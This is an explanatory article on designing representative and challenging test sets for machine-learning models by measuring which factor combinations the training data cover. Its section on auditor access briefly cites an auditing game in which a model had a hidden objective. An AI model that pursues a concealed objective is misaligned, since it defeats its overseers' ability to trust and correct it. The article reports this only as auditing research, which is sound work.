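# Designing a test set from what the training data covers: representative and challenging tests of machine-learning models

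## Two purposes of a test set and what the tester knows of the training data

A test set is a collection of examples with known correct answers that engineers use to check a machine-learning model. People usually have to supply the answers, and their time is expensive, so a tester can afford only a limited number of examples and has to choose them. The choice depends on what the tester wants to find out about the model and what the tester knows about the model's training data.

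In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed how much a model's answers can depend on its training data. They built a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. Its training set, the examples from which it learned, consisted of 20 photographs, each labelled with the correct answer, "husky" or "wolf". The researchers had picked the photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

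Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and 10 of the 27 trusted it to work well in the real world. That number fell to 3 after the students also saw explanations from LIME, the researchers' tool for marking the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. *LIMEtree* (2020), a later paper on such explanations, casts doubt on LIME's explanation for the husky picture. LIME paints over patches of an image, but a patch of snow painted in its own average colour still looks like snow, and using black instead produced a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the make-up of the training set themselves, so this doubt does not apply to it.

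In their slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) look for the cause in the make-up of the training set. LIME highlights the snow, but the classifier relied on it because the training set had no huskies in snow and no wolves in town.

A random held-out split, the usual way to make a test set, would have missed this. Developers shuffle the examples they have collected, train on most of them and test on the rest. If Ribeiro and colleagues had held back five of their 20 photographs, each would have shown a wolf in snow or a husky without snow, because the pool contained nothing else. A classifier that relies only on snow would have got all five right, and it would have done just as well on photographs held back from a larger pool with the same gap.

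In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also report a failure they did not set up deliberately. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects, which the researchers had collected separately. The second figure is little better than chance. The classifier had relied on message headers and authors' names. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such clues, scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who compared only the held-out scores would have chosen the model that did worse on the web pages.

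Engineers call such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on a distribution shift. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in the paper whose title the slides share, make the general point that a held-out sample tests a model only on data from the same distribution as its training data. The same is true of k-fold cross-validation, which uses each part of the pool once as the test set. They argue that one should expect the distribution to differ in real use.

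### How often the model fails, and where

A tester may want to know how often a model will fail in use, for instance to decide whether to release it. A tester may instead want to know where the model fails, so that developers can fix it or operators can avoid using it on those inputs. One set of examples is rarely good for both purposes.

Suppose a better husky-and-wolf classifier goes into use, and 5% of the photographs it receives show a pairing of animal and background that is absent from the training set. The classifier gets 40% of those right and 98% of the rest, so its accuracy in use is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951, or about 95%. A tester who labels 200 photographs drawn at random from those in use can expect about ten failures. The standard error of the accuracy estimate is √(0.951 × 0.049 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough for many decisions. But only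 about ten of the 200 photographs will show an unfamiliar pairing, and the classifier will get about six of those wrong. If the six are a mixture of huskies in snow, wolves in woods and wolves in town, the tester has perhaps two of each and cannot tell which pairing the classifier gets wrong most often.

If the tester instead uses all 200 labels on unfamiliar pairings, the classifier will misclassify about 120 photographs, which is plenty for comparing one pairing with another. But its accuracy on this set is 40%, about 55 points below its accuracy in use. To estimate accuracy in use from this result, the tester would have to know how common such photographs are and how accurate the classifier is on all the others.

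Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, describe the same choice for deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition. A sample that imitates use contains failures at roughly the rate they occur in use, so the more accurate the network, the more labels go to inputs it handles correctly. Adversarial inputs, which testers construct to make a network fail, expose many failures but may not resemble anything the network will receive in use. Labels are scarce in both cases. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, note that testers can often collect inputs from the field, but good labels for them are expensive.

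Guerriero and colleagues warn that a representative sample reflects only the conditions it was drawn from. If those conditions drift after the test, the model's real accuracy may be well below the estimate.

A single test set can serve both purposes to some extent. Guerriero and colleagues' method favours inputs that seem likely to fail, then corrects the accuracy estimate for this bias. In their experiments it found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its estimates were about as precise. *DeepSample* (2024) likewise aims to keep the test set small, estimate accuracy faithfully and expose failures. Such methods need a pool of inputs from actual use and a signal that correlates with failure, such as the network's confidence or an input's distance from the training data. If the signal is poor, the tester must again choose between the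 two purposes.

### Covering the conditions of use or aiming at the gaps

A tester needs some knowledge of the training data to use distance from it as a signal. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) distinguishes black-box knowledge, where the tester cannot inspect the training data, from white-box knowledge, where the tester can find out what the data contains and lacks.

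The approach comes from software testing. The tester describes each input by factors, such as the animal, the background and the season. Each factor takes one of a finite set of values. An interaction is a combination of values of two or more factors, such as husky with snow. Two animals and three backgrounds (snow, woods and town) give six interactions.

Lanus and Freeman write that a tester with black-box knowledge designs the test set to cover the interactions of the "intended operating envelope", the range of inputs and circumstances for which people mean to use the model. Here that means photographs of all six kinds. They include huskies in snow because huskies do stand in snow, and the tester doesn't know that these photographs fill a gap in the training data. If the model fails on most of them, the tester may begin to suspect the gap. Lanus and colleagues list guessing at the training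 data among the uses of such tests.

White-box knowledge lets the tester subtract one list of interactions from another. If the training photographs show wolves in snow, and huskies in woods and in town, three of the six possible interactions are missing: husky with snow, wolf with woods, and wolf with town. An input is covered if all its interactions appear in the training set and uncovered otherwise, so the tester can now sort photographs into the two groups. According to Lanus and Freeman, such set differences can yield either a representative or a challenging test set. They also let the tester separate performance on what the model has learned from generalization to what it has never seen, which a single score combines. A tester who cannot see the training data may observe a high score on huskies in snow without knowing which of the two abilities produced it.

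Cody and colleagues call covered inputs "structurally representative" and uncovered ones "structurally challenging", where "representative" means similar in composition to the training data. On a test set of only covered inputs, the classifier in the earlier example would score 98%, although its accuracy in use is 95%. To represent use, a test set must contain covered and uncovered inputs in the proportions in which they occur in use, or the tester must weight the results to restore those proportions. The proportions cannot be determined from the training data, so even a tester with full white-box knowledge also needs to know the operating conditions.

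A gap also doesn't prove that a model will fail. Models can generalize to cases missing from their training data, and the tester may have chosen factors that don't affect the model. Cody and colleagues' classifier did worse on uncovered images of rotated handwritten digits than on covered ones, which is evidence that gaps can predict poor performance, but experiments are needed to show how far this holds elsewhere.

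### Access to the model and knowledge of its data

In most of the testing literature, "black-box" and "white-box" describe access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the usual scale. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the tester see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes), and train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same separation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training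 data.

Other writers combine the two. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a white-box investigator has both the weights and the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-box access with minimal information and white-box access with comprehensive information. Chandrasekaran, Mayer, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, also define the terms by both weights and data. Lanus and Freeman co-authored that paper, which appeared in the same month as their own. In their own paper, they call combinatorial testing "a black-box approach" because it requires no view inside the system, then a few paragraphs later apply it with white-box knowledge of the training data. These uses don't contradict each other,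 but readers have to check each time which meaning the author intends.

Granting both kinds of access together also makes results hard to interpret. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The teams differed in both respects, so the outcome alone cannot show whether the weights or the data made the difference. The paper's own experiments vary access to internals separately, though "data" there means the number of queries an auditor may make. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to internals in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's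 response to one input as its response to another. Both tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, but the first result fits the arithmetic above, because the accuracy of an estimated average depends mostly on how many inputs one can check.

Access to the model and knowledge of the training data can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | Tester knows the training data | Tester does not know the training data |
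|---|---|---|
| Tester can inspect the model | A department commissions its own language model and receives both weights and data | A researcher downloads a model whose developer has not disclosed the data |
| Tester can only query the model | A government supplies the data for a model but has no rights to its internals | An agency buys drones with a language model built in |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the department in the first cell. Its software extracts names and relationships from free-text records of financial transactions. Under the contract, the department gets both the training data and the weights, so its testers can look for gaps in the data and study how the model works.

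The government in the cell below has less access but can find gaps just as well. Cody and colleagues had this case in mind, since customers such as governments often acquire a model without full intellectual property rights to it, and the supplier of the training and test data may lack those rights too. Their method compares two datasets and needs only the classifier's answers. A department is partly in this position when it fine-tunes a finished language model, training it further on its own documents. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this grey-box. The department can measure what its own documents cover but cannot see the much larger body of text on which the model was first trained.

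With downloadable models the situation is often reversed, and a tester may have all of a model's weights but be unable to tell whether a given test input is new to it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models, and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 points out of 100 across all subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

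Chandrasekaran and colleagues' example for the last cell is an agency that wants small drones to search natural disaster sites. Operators command the drones by text message, and a language model inside each drone turns the messages into instructions. The agency has no information about the model or its data and cannot alter either, but it can test the drones before committing to a large purchase. It knows where the drones will fly and that operators will mostly dictate their messages, so the text will come from speech transcription. It can use such facts to build its test set.

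## Describing the operating conditions and choosing the factors that matter

The husky example has two factors, both obvious once someone has found the fault. In practice, a tester starts from a description of use, such as "find aircraft at airfields in Europe and the contiguous United States, all year round", and has to turn it into a list of factors and values before anyone can measure what a dataset covers. Software testers call such a list an input parameter model. Lanus and Freeman note that combinatorial testing needs discrete values, so the tester also has to divide quantities such as angles into ranges.

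An early machine-learning example comes from the car industry. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues modelled a scene in which a child crosses the road at a junction in front of an approaching car, and the car's camera software has to detect the child. A domain expert described the scene with ten factors. Seven concern the surroundings: time of day, haze or fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road and shadows on the road. The other three concern the person: adult or child, contrast with the background, and whether the person is walking, jogging or cycling.

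The ten factors give 11,520 cells, where a cell is one full combination of values. They give only 323 pairs of values, and a single image contains 45 of those, one for each pair of factors. The researchers added the constraint that a wet or icy street always shows reflections, which removed 2,304 cells, a fifth of the total, but only two pairs. PICT, an open-source program that builds test sets to cover such combinations, covered all 321 remaining pairs with 21 test cases and every possible triple with 73. When the researchers drew 21 cases at random instead, they missed about 28 pairs on average. They typically needed about 100 random cases to include every pair.

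Covering pairs of conditions makes sense for ordinary software because, according to studies cited by Gladisch and colleagues, many errors there result from a single condition or from two together. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many such errors are also deterministic, so a combination that triggers one has to appear in the test set only once. A learned model, however, can fail on some images of a combination and succeed on others. If it misses 60% of children in fog, it still detects the other 40%, so a single foggy image may not reveal the problem. The 21 test cases are therefore best treated as descriptions, each of which needs several images.

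Experts are one source of factors, and they tend to know different things. Gladisch and colleagues had computer-vision specialists and driver-assistance specialists build separate models, which a software tool then combined. Accident reports can reveal conditions that both groups missed. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) use such reports to show that several conditions can combine in one accident, and quote a report of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against its background. A tester who reads that report would add vehicle colour and background brightness to the list of factors and test them together, because each may cause no failure on its own.

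### A worked example with satellite images

Metadata, the facts stored with an image such as the time and angle at which a satellite took it, are often the easiest source of factors. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) presents 253 satellite scenes of 112 locations, in which annotators marked about 14,700 aircraft. The look angle, measured from straight down, ranges from 3.2° to 29.6°, and the sun is between 10.7° and 79.0° above the horizon. The scenes come from all four seasons; 78.3% have clear skies, 12.6% have clouds and 9.1% have snow.

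A tester could build the following model for the aircraft detector from such metadata and a map.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Landscape | forest, grassland, mountains, Arctic |
| Season | winter, spring, summer, autumn |
| Weather | clear, cloud, snow |
| Sun elevation | below 35°, 35° to 60°, above 60° |
| Look angle | below 10°, 10° to 20°, above 20° |

The five factors give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 cells and 115 pairs of values. Landscape and season form 16 pairs with each other. Each also forms 12 pairs with each of the other three factors, for a total of 72, and those three factors form 27 pairs among themselves.

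Some of these combinations cannot occur. North of the Arctic Circle the sun never rises above about 47°, and from December to February it stays below 60° everywhere in Europe and the contiguous United States. The tester can therefore exclude two pairs, Arctic with high sun and winter with high sun, which leaves 113 pairs and 369 cells.

Even a dataset as large as RarePlanes cannot fill those 369 cells, since it has only 253 scenes. The shortage is worse for rare values such as snow, which appears in 123 of the cells but only about 23 of the scenes. Covering the pairs is much easier, because each scene contains ten of them.

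Metadata also reflect what was easy to record or simulate. Shermeyer and colleagues published 50,000 simulated images alongside the real ones, and a quarter of the simulated images show rain, which is not among the weather conditions they list for the real scenes. A tester who copied the simulator's settings would include rain without any real images of it, and would have to decide whether the detector's users need that condition tested.

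### Bins and exclusions

Poorly chosen boundaries in the table can hide a gap in the training data. Suppose the detector misses aircraft only at look angles above 27°, and the steepest training image was taken at 21°. The value "above 20°" then counts as covered, although the training data contain nothing from the range where the detector fails. Finer bins would expose the gap, but using nine ranges each for sun elevation and look angle would increase the model from 432 cells to 3,888 and from 115 pairs to 319, before exclusions.

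The aviation regulator EASA wants evidence that tests cover the whole of a system's intended operating conditions, so the size of the model describing those conditions matters a good deal to anyone seeking approval. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a fixed order of steps. Testers first merge closely related factors, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that the merger hides no difference that affects safety. They then look for dependencies between factors and use them to exclude combinations. Finally, they divide what remains into bins, with finer bins for quantities that matter more for safety.

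The researchers applied this to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 bins). Together these give 55,296,000 cells. They reduced the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one bin each, which left 192,000 cells.

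One constraint follows from the aircraft's vertical speed limit. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can climb or descend about 533 feet in ten seconds. If the other aircraft flies level and is more than 633 feet above or below, the two cannot come within 100 feet of each other in that time, so the tester can leave the case out. Another constraint removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together the constraints cut the model to 76,416 cells. The team's existing 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%.

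The justifications for these reductions vary. The altitude limit is based on physics. The other aircraft's vertical speed needed only one bin because the earlier simulations always kept that aircraft level. Real aircraft also climb and descend, and full coverage of the reduced model would provide no evidence about those cases. Aircraft moving apart are safe only while neither changes course, and a faulty system could advise a pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft. Stefani and colleagues describe their exclusions as conservative, and they would exclude a merely improbable combination only if the certification authority agrees. A tester would still do well to record whether each excluded combination is impossible or only seems unimportant.

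### Images and text without ready factors

Many datasets have no useful metadata, so the tester has to get factors from somewhere else. Gladisch and colleagues faced this problem with Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes. Its images come with segmentation maps, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, rider or tunnel. The researchers made each of the 34 classes a factor with two values, present or absent, and counted a class as present if it covered more than 50 pixels. There were 2,244 possible pairs of values from two different factors. The training images covered 89.8% of these pairs, and the validation images, which developers use to compare versions of a model, covered 82.9%. The validation images contained no tunnels, so developers could not use them to tell which version handles tunnels best.

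Such labels describe only what the annotators set out to mark. The Cityscapes classes are kinds of object and surface, so a tester who relied on them would miss fog and darkness. Some gaps were also artefacts. Licence plates and the car carrying the camera were among the classes with the most missing pairs, because each had the same value in every training image.

People can add the missing labels by hand, or a second model can add them more cheaply, but the second model's mistakes can hide gaps in the data. Suppose a training set has 3,000 pictures of huskies, none of them in snow, and the labelling model wrongly labels 2% of snowless pictures as "snow". About 60 husky pictures then carry that label, and the dataset's most important gap, huskies in snow, appears to be covered. A tester should look at the images for any combination of factors that appears only rarely.

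Another option is to use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, its learned representation, in which similar images usually lie close together. DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, flags images that have too few similar neighbours. Its documentation gives the example of a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches, a gap that an ordinary check of the metadata would probably miss. A person still has to look at the flagged images and work out what they have in common. If the dataset has no cows on beaches, or no huskies in snow, there is no such image to flag, and the tester would have to bring in images from actual use and look for those that lie far from the training data.

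*CIT4DNN* (2024) applies combinatorial testing to the internal numbers of a model that generates images. The tester can then create images for combinations that nobody collected, but these numbers may not correspond to anything an operator would recognise, such as fog. Any learned representation can also lose distinctions that matter. Stefani and colleagues warn that inputs with different meanings may end up close together in it, so a region can look well covered even though one kind of input is missing.

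For text, it can be easier to set a factor before the text is produced than to work it out afterwards. The operators of the search drones described earlier dictate their commands, and the resulting messages don't record how windy it was. A tester can have the same people speak the same commands indoors and in strong wind, and will then know the wind conditions for every message.

### Testing whether a factor matters

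A list made in any of these ways will probably include factors that make no difference to the model. In *Coverage for Identifying Critical Metadata in Machine Learning Operating Envelopes*, Lanus, Lee, Pol and colleagues (2024) proposed an experiment called systematic inclusion and exclusion to find the factors that do. As Lanus and Freeman describe it, the tester first sets aside a universal test set that contains every interaction, then trains a model from scratch on a training set that leaves out one interaction. The tester runs the model on the universal test set and compares its results on items that contain the left-out interaction with its results on the rest. The tester repeats this for each interaction, keeping the size of the training set, the network's design and the training settings the same.

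A difference between the two groups could also mean that the items with the left-out interaction are harder. Suppose a classifier trained without huskies in snow gets 40% of them right and 98% of everything else. If a control model that was trained with huskies in snow gets 97% of them right, their absence from the training data explains the first model's errors. If the control also gets 40%, huskies in snow are hard to recognise whether or not the training data include them.

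The researchers tried the method on RarePlanes, with five factors from the metadata. They measured precision (the share of the model's detections that are aircraft), recall (the share of aircraft that the model finds) and F1, a single score that combines the two. The slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman report the following p-values from logistic regressions. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect, and researchers commonly take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

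| Factor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 | 0.0218 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 | 0.0627 |
| Look angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 | 0.3729 |

Biome, hour of day and resolution had statistically significant effects on both precision and recall at the usual threshold. Season had a significant effect only on recall, and look angle had no significant effect on either. In the control, where the training data included the interactions, the p-values were 0.4225 for precision, 0.9008 for recall and 0.7140 for F1, so the test items were not noticeably harder for the control. This suggests that the missing training data caused the differences.

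Running fifteen tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033. Biome and hour of day still pass on every measure, but resolution and season do not. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect, and a high one doesn't prove that there is no effect.

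The result for look angle is hard to interpret. Shermeyer and colleagues note that the resolution of their images depends on the look angle, with pixels covering 0.31 to 0.39 metres on the ground. A training set without the coarsest images therefore probably lacks many of the steepest views too, yet resolution passed the usual threshold and look angle fell far short of it. The researchers may have divided the two quantities into bins that don't match, or the difference may be partly due to chance. Dropping look angle from the model on this evidence would be rash, and the data contain no angles above 29.6° in any case.

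The experiment also takes a lot of computing time, because each left-out interaction needs its own training run. For the satellite model above, leaving out each single value in turn takes 17 runs, and leaving out each possible pair takes 113. Training is partly random, so a careful tester would repeat each run. Running every pair three times would take 339 runs, or about 85 days on one machine at six hours per run.

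Keeping the training sets equal in size also means discarding data. Without the clear-sky scenes, only about 55 of the 253 RarePlanes scenes remain, so every other training set would have to shrink to 55 scenes or fewer. The tester would then learn which gaps hurt a model trained on little data, but the same gaps might be harmless with a larger training set. A tester who cannot retrain the model can only run the experiment on a substitute and hope that the gaps affect the real model in the same way.

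### Irrelevant and missing factors

Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage figures can mislead if the tester includes factors that don't matter or leaves out ones that do. The two mistakes have different effects.

An irrelevant factor adds coverage gaps that cause no failures. In the earlier husky-and-wolf example, 5% of photographs are uncovered, and the classifier gets 40% of those right and 98% of the rest. Suppose the tester adds camera brand, which makes no difference to the classifier, and another 15% of photographs become uncovered because the training set lacks some pairing of brand and animal. Accuracy on uncovered photographs is now (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.98) / 0.20 = 0.835, so the original gap looks far less dangerous than it is. If the tester labels 200 uncovered photographs, about 33 will reveal failures, compared with 120 before camera brand was added. The tester can find the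 mistake by breaking the results down by missing interaction, because the classifier does about as well on photographs that are uncovered only because of camera brand as on covered ones.

Leaving out a factor that matters hides real gaps in the training data. If the tester records animal and season but not background, and the training set has both animals in every season, every photograph counts as covered, even one whose combination of animal and background is missing from the training set. A random sample of photographs from actual use still gives the right overall accuracy, even if nobody recorded the background. A test set that fills each combination of animal and season with the easiest photographs to find can give the wrong accuracy. For example, the tester might take all the winter huskies from a kennel that keeps its yard clear of snow, so the test would include no huskies on snow.

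The usual sign of a missing factor is that results vary within a cell by more than chance would explain. If the classifier gets 49 of 50 winter huskies right at the kennel and 20 of 50 on a sledding trail, the two places must differ in some way that the model of the operating conditions leaves out. Similarly, a tester who had described the newsgroup posts from the previous section only by subject and length could not have explained that classifier's poor results on web pages, because neither factor covers headers or authors' names.

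Testers often find such a factor only after they have built the test set. Gladisch and colleagues tried adding one, road friction with four levels, to a 15-factor model of roads and lanes for which PICT had already produced 420 test cases. Normal friction was implicit in all the existing cases, so PICT had to add 63 new ones to cover the new pairs. When the researchers instead assigned a friction level to each old case at random, nine out of ten attempts needed no new cases and the tenth needed one. It therefore helps to let circumstances outside the model vary while collecting test data, and to keep all of each item's metadata, even if no factor uses them yet.

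## Measuring what the training set covers and what it lacks

A tester who has chosen the factors can have a computer list every interaction in a dataset and compare that list with the interactions that could occur. The tester first picks t, the number of factors in each interaction. Let Uₜ be the set of all valid t-way interactions, and Dₜ the set of those that appear at least once in dataset D. With vertical bars for the number of members in a set, combinatorial coverage (CC) is

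CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|.

Lanus and Freeman illustrate the measure with four animals and three factors, each with two values.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three factors form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 12 two-way interactions. The animals cover ten of them, so CC₂ = 10/12 = 0.83. The two missing interactions are hair without live birth and ocean habitat without live birth.

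Coverage does not measure how common a missing interaction is in use. The two missing interactions count equally in this figure, but they would occur at very different rates in use. The only living animals with hair that lay eggs are the platypus and the echidnas. Most fish lay eggs, so the other missing interaction would occur very often for a model that classifies sea animals.

The result also depends on t. All six single values appear in the table, so CC₁ is 1. Four animals can show at most four of the eight possible triples, and these four do, so CC₃ is 0.5. Three of the four missing triples contain one of the missing pairs. The fourth is a hairless animal that bears live young and lives in the woods. The table contains all three of its pairs, but each in a different animal. The adder, a snake that bears live young and can live in woodland, fits this description, and a tester who measured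 only pairs would count it as covered.

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example from ordinary software testing of coverage falling as interactions involve more variables. Engineers' hand-written tests for the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered 78.6% of two-way interactions on average, 57% of three-way, 40.2% of four-way and 13% of six-way.

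An overall figure can also hide where the gaps are. In another example from the same paper, tests for a system with four two-valued factors cover 19 of 24 pairs of values, or 79%. Two of the six pairs of factors have full coverage and three have 75%, but the last has only 50%. The 79% figure is misleading if the factors in that last pair matter most to the model.

Coverage also depends on which combinations the tester counts in the denominator. Kuhn and colleagues describe a small simulation of a self-driving vehicle that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but not snow in sunshine or dry weather under cloud. If the tester assumes that the data contain every combination worth considering, coverage of these pairs is 2/2, or 100%. If the two missing combinations are also among the vehicle's operating conditions, coverage is 2/4, or 50%.

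### Comparing two datasets

CC compares a dataset with every interaction that could occur, so it doesn't show how two datasets differ. The training set in the husky example contains three of the six possible interactions (wolf with snow, husky with woods and husky with town), so its CC is 0.5. A test set with only the other three also has a CC of 0.5, although the two sets have no interactions in common.

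Set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) compares the two sets directly. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, give a formula that, for datasets A and B, amounts to

SDCCₜ(A, B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|,

where Aₜ \ Bₜ is the set of interactions that appear in A but not in B. The result is 0 if B contains every interaction in A, and 1 if it contains none of them. For the two husky datasets it is 1.

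SDCC depends on the order of the two datasets. Suppose the test set contains all six interactions. SDCC(test, training) is then 3/6 = 0.5, because half of the interactions in the test set are missing from the training set. SDCC(training, test) is 0/3 = 0, because the test set contains every interaction in the training set. A tester who swapped the two datasets by mistake would conclude that the training set had no gap.

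Measured coverage also depends on whether the tester counts the correct answer as a factor. The husky training set contains all three backgrounds, so the gap appears only when background and animal are considered together. Cody and Freeman's definition counts the classes as factors. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, leave them out, so their method would miss the huskies in snow unless the tester entered the animal as a factor.

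### Aircraft in Northern and Southern California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced SDCC and tried it on transfer learning, which here means using a model trained on one dataset to classify images from another. The model classified satellite images by whether they contained an aircraft. One dataset came from Southern California and the other from Northern California.

In their 2024 abstract, Kuhn and colleagues say the two datasets contain 21,151 and 10,849 images, but don't name the regions. Only the model trained on the larger set lost accuracy when tested on the other set. Lanus and Freeman report that the model trained on Southern images lost accuracy on Northern ones, so the larger set must be the Southern one. The coverage figures below come from the slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman.

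| | Trained on South, used on North | Trained on North, used on South |
|---|---|---|
| CC of the training set | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Share of the other region's interactions in the training set | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| SDCC(other region, training set) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy in the other region | dropped | did not drop |

The South contains 83% of all possible interactions, and the North contains 98% of those, so about 81% of the possible interactions appear in both datasets. About 12% appear only in the North, 2% only in the South and 5% in neither, so neither dataset can show how a model would perform on that 5%.

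The size of the training set doesn't explain the drop, because the model that lost accuracy had almost twice as many training images as the other. SDCC correctly indicates which of the two directions had the drop, but a measure unrelated to the cause would have had a 50% chance of doing the same. Two datasets are also too few to show how large SDCC has to be before accuracy falls.

The Northern images may also simply be harder. A tester could check this by running the model trained in the North on the same Northern test images, a control like the one in the experiment on left-out interactions. The tester would also want to know whether the Southern model's errors fall mostly on images with interactions missing from its training set. This can't be determined from an SDCC of 0.12, which is a share of interactions. The share of images with at least one missing interaction may be much higher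 or lower.

An experiment that changed the training data gives more useful evidence here. Lanus and Freeman describe how researchers added a small number of images from the target dataset to the original training set and retrained the model. The model became more accurate when they used SDCC to pick images that filled gaps than when they picked the same number at random.

### Counting how often an interaction appears

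CC and SDCC treat an interaction that appears once the same as one that appears a thousand times. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs: 500 wolves in snow, 499 huskies in woods or town, and one husky in snow. That single photograph raises CC from 3/6 to 4/6 because huskies in snow now count as covered. But a classifier that labels a photograph "wolf" whenever it detects snow gets 999 of the 1,000 right, so learning to recognise the remaining husky would raise its training accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

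Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that a model learns by adjusting its weights over many repeated examples, so a combination that appears only once may not affect its behaviour. In a pilot study with one open-source dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms, they measured how often each combination appeared in the training data and examined how skew, an imbalance in those frequencies, affected performance.

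Skew raised performance in some cases and lowered it in others, possibly because extra examples of a difficult combination can help more than extra examples of an easy one. A tester therefore can't assume that the most balanced training set will produce the best model. Methods for ranking features by their importance to a model also did not predict the effect of skew, so such a ranking is a poor guide to which imbalance to correct.

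Their third finding was that adding more data may not remove the effect. The husky example shows one way this could happen. If the developers collect ten times as many photographs from the same sources, they can expect ten huskies in snow among 10,000, and the snow rule still gets 99.9% of the photographs right. Looking specifically for huskies in snow would raise their proportion. The pilot used only one dataset, so it can't show how common these effects are.

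A tester can also compare how often combinations appear in each dataset. Kuhn and colleagues (2021) suggest flagging a combination if it appears more than T times as often in one dataset as in another, where the tester chooses T. Suppose huskies in snow make up 40 of 1,000 photographs from actual use but only 2 of 1,000 training photographs. With T = 10, the tester would flag this combination because 40 is more than 10 × 2, whereas SDCC would count it as covered. If the datasets differ in size, the tester should compare proportions instead of raw counts.

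Another option is to count a combination as covered only if a minimum number of items contain it, as Asudeh and colleagues do. They cite a rule of thumb of about 30, and a recommendation from survey research of 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. These numbers come from statistics on people, and an image classifier may need a quite different number of photographs.

### Finding gaps among many factors

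With k factors of v values each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ possible t-way interactions, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. For 20 factors with four values each, this gives the following totals.

| t | Possible interactions | Interactions in a single item |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 190 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 4,845 |

A person could read a list of missing pairs, but not a list of several hundred thousand missing four-way interactions. Most of the longer list would be repetition anyway. If the training set has no huskies in snow, it also has no huskies in snow at night, and none in snow at night in January.

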